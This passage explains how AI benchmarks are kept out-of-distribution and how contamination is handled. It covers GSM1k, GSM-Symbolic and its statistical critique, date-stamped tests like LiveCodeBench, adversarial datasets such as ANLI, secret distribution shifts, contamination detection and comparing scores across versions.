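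GSM1k was nearly a sealed test with a planned release date. Scale AI kept it private but promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. Testing models that run only on their developers' servers meant sending the problems to those companies, so Scale AI held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked. The dataset, *gsm1k*, now has a public page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. For models trained since its release, GSM1k's problems are no better protected than GSM8K's.

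### New names and numbers

An easier way to get new items is to turn old ones into templates. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with 100 GSM8K problems in *GSM-Symbolic*. Each template keeps a problem's structure but varies its names and numbers, subject to conditions such as the answer being a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each problem, or 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models.

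They also made versions with one or two extra clauses that affect the answer, and others with an extra clause that looks relevant but isn't. One problem with an irrelevant clause says that Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

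| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 35.5% | 20.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to scores, especially for GPT-4o. Adding clauses lowered most scores much more, but it also made the problems harder. The drop caused by an irrelevant clause is better evidence of a shortcut, because the clause doesn't change the calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that models turn such clauses into operations because similar statements in their training problems were relevant.

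In another experiment, Phi-3.5 was trained on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, generated from 50 separate templates. Its score rose slightly on problems with one extra clause but fell on problems with two. This is only one small model, but the result shows that training on one kind of change need not help even with a closely related one.

The drop in scores on problems with new names and numbers is disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact and tested whether its 50 scores on new versions differed from it. But if a model's true accuracy is 85%, its score on only 100 problems has a standard error of about 3.6 points, more than half the drop for Phi-3.5-mini.

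In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change, even before correcting for the 20 tests. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals. When the researchers allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. They found only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral-7B, for which they had no explanation other than patterns learned from training data.

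In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but they don't adopt those assumptions. A non-significant result doesn't show that a model's accuracy stayed the same, since 100 templates may be too few to detect a small drop. Of the 25 models, 21 did clearly better on the original problems, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all the models answered the same 100 originals, which may happen to be slightly easier than their variants.

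These results are weak evidence about current models, because Długosz and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, none of them recent. The test's public templates matter more for its future, because anyone can generate practice problems from them. The fresh numbers therefore protect against memorised answers but not against practice. Zhang and colleagues add that tests of this type cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, because they vary only the numbers.

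### Items with dates

LiveCodeBench, from 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records when each appeared, so researchers can score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff. LiveBench, also from 2024, regularly adds questions based on recent material, such as maths competitions and news articles.

Testing a model only on problems published after its training data end protects well against memorised answers, as long as developers state that date correctly. But the new problems differ in kind from the old ones only if their source has changed. Organisers of programming contests write new problems every month, but for the same kind of contest, and a model can be trained on many years of earlier ones. This similarity is a problem if people take the score as evidence that the model can cope with unfamiliar work, but not if they only want to predict how well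 it will do in programming contests.

Excluding problems published before a model's training data end also limits the size of the test. Suppose a benchmark gains 40 problems a month. A model whose training data ended three months ago can be tested on only 120 problems, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. A fair comparison of two models can use only problems published after both models' training data end, so the fewest problems are available for the newest models, which people most want to compare.

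### Writers who try to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, a natural language inference dataset built in rounds. A crowd worker saw a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a sentence that fitted the label but that a particular model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's answer and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the later ones. Other people then checked the label. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and asked workers to fool that one. The researchers hoped to create a "moving post" instead of a benchmark that models would soon master.

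Workers found it harder to fool the model in later rounds. In the first round, 18.3% of the sentences they wrote led to a confirmed model error, compared with 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The first two rounds used Wikipedia passages, while the third also included news, fiction and speech. On Wikipedia passages alone, the third-round rate was 6.9%.

BERT's scores show how quickly each round lost some of its difficulty:

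| BERT's training data | Test, round 1 | Test, round 2 | Test, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| The same, plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

BERT's score of zero on the first round's test, where guessing would give about 33%, is uninformative by itself because that test contains only items BERT got wrong. The later rounds targeted a different model, RoBERTa, so BERT's scores on them are more informative. Adding round 2's training data raised BERT's score by 12.6 points on round 2's test but by only 4.1 on round 3's. Adding round 3's own data then raised the round 3 score by 12.7 points. Training on one round's data helped only a little with the next round, so the new rounds did provide a fresh test. But each round became easier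 once developers could train on data from the same source.

Part of the gain from training on ANLI seems to come from learning the habits of individual writers. Nie and colleagues reserved some workers for the test, so that none of these workers' sentences appeared in the training data. Before training on ANLI, BERT scored 19.9% on their items and 19.8% on the whole test. After training on all three rounds, it scored 46.3% on their items and 50.5% on the whole test. RoBERTa's scores followed the same pattern.

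Dynabench, a platform from 2021, turned this method into a continuing process. A new model can still do well on such tests just by making different mistakes from the model they were written to fool. Bowman and Dahl describe how a developer could arrange this on purpose by training the new model on text that the targeted model never saw. They would rather keep an ordinary benchmark and hold occasional contests in which people try to fool each of several systems, then compare how hard each one was to fool. Every system would then face attacks aimed at its own weaknesses, so merely making different mistakes would bring no advantage.

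Dynamic benchmarking also has theoretical limits. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies whether models keep improving over repeated rounds of it. In the paper's basic design, people find the current model's mistakes, add them to the data and train the next model on the mixture. The final system takes a majority vote of all the models.

Suppose each model gets 1% of its training mixture wrong, and half of the second model's mixture consists of the first model's mistakes. If all of the second model's errors fall in that half, it repeats 2% of those mistakes, which is 0.02% of all items. A majority vote of three models is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong. The vote's error rate is therefore at most proportional to ε², where ε is the error rate of a single model.

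Shirali and colleagues prove that the error can remain at ε²/8 or above however many rounds are run, because later models can lose what earlier ones learned. In simulations on CIFAR-10 and SNLI, the error levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible. They also show that wrong labels do increasing damage. No model can learn to predict random labels, so models keep getting these items wrong, and the items come to make up a large part of the data.

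The theory concerns improving models rather than contamination, but it bears on how long adversarial rounds can keep a test useful. Experience is also limited, as Shirali and colleagues knew of no study with more rounds than the 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021).

### Changes kept secret until scoring

The most thorough remedy is to test models on a new kind of distribution shift and keep it secret until they have been scored. Mintun and colleagues in effect did this once, when they tested existing augmentation methods on ten corruptions that their developers had never seen. LAION-C did the same for models that predated it. The ARC Prize Foundation wants this to become normal practice. *ARC-AGI-3* states that private test sets will have to be OOD relative to anything public to measure real generalisation.

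Once the organiser explains the results, developers know which change the test used, so an organiser who thinks of twelve kinds of change and uses three a year will run out after four years. If developers prepare for each change after its release, they may eventually have practised on so many that their models also cope better with new ones. This would be real progress, which the organiser could measure with the next undisclosed change.

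Secrecy makes this kind of test harder to judge, because developers can't object to a change they haven't seen, even if it makes the task impossible or alters the right answer. Independent reviewers could inspect the items in confidence, and people unfamiliar with the test could try to solve them. An organiser who never reveals the change can keep using it, but has the same problem as the institute with the sealed test.

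### Looking for contamination afterwards

Researchers can't yet reliably tell whether a model has trained on a test, so they can't keep an old test in use by excluding the contaminated models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tried ten detection methods on models that reason step by step and found that many did little better than chance. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports average AUCs of 0.70 and 0.64 for its best method on two models. Guessing gives 0.5, so even the better result is too unreliable to support an accusation of contamination.

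Better detectors would solve only part of the problem, because most look for signs that a model has seen particular test items. A model could practise on a million similar puzzles without seeing any from the test. A detector would then be correct to find no contamination, but that would not show that the test was OOD for the model.

### Comparing scores from different versions

Every renewal makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones. Suppose model A scored 80% on last year's version of a test and model B scores 76% on this year's. B looks worse, but the new version may be harder. The difference has two parts:

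B(new) − A(old) = [B(new) − A(new)] + [A(new) − A(old)].

If model A scored 80% on the old version of a test and model B scores 76% on the new one, the organiser can compare them by running A on the new version too. If A scores 68% there, B is 8 points better than A on the same version, and A's score is 12 points lower than it was on the old version.

Those 12 points could mean that the new items are harder or that A was prepared for the old ones. GSM1k included checks with people and older models to separate these explanations, but few benchmarks have similar checks. The comparison also requires access to A, which its owner may have withdrawn. Keeping some old items in every version would help link scores across versions, but those items will have been exposed the longest.

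How often to renew a test depends on what people want to learn from it. Someone choosing between this month's models needs fresh items and can ignore last year's scores. Studying progress over five years requires a stable scale, and rerunning saved copies of old models on each new test is better for this than relying on their old scores.

### What a retired test can still show

A test is out-of-distribution relative to a particular training set, so its age alone doesn't matter. HANS is as good a test of the original BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI as it was in 2019, because neither the training data nor the test has changed. For a newer model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, researchers would also have to check whether its pretraining text includes HANS.

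Old public tests are still useful for diagnosing a model whose training data are known. They also suit controlled experiments, such as training the same model with and without drawings, because the researchers decide what the model sees. Public test items help here, since other people can check the labels and repeat the work.

Low scores remain informative for longer than high ones. Contamination can't explain why a model fails a test that its developers could have prepared it for, although hard items or wrong labels might. A developer can also run an old test on each new version of a model to check for lost abilities.

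When a model's training data are secret, a high score shows only that the model can handle items of the kind in the test, which may be all a user needs. A newer test is needed to find out whether the model can handle a kind of change that was absent from its training data.
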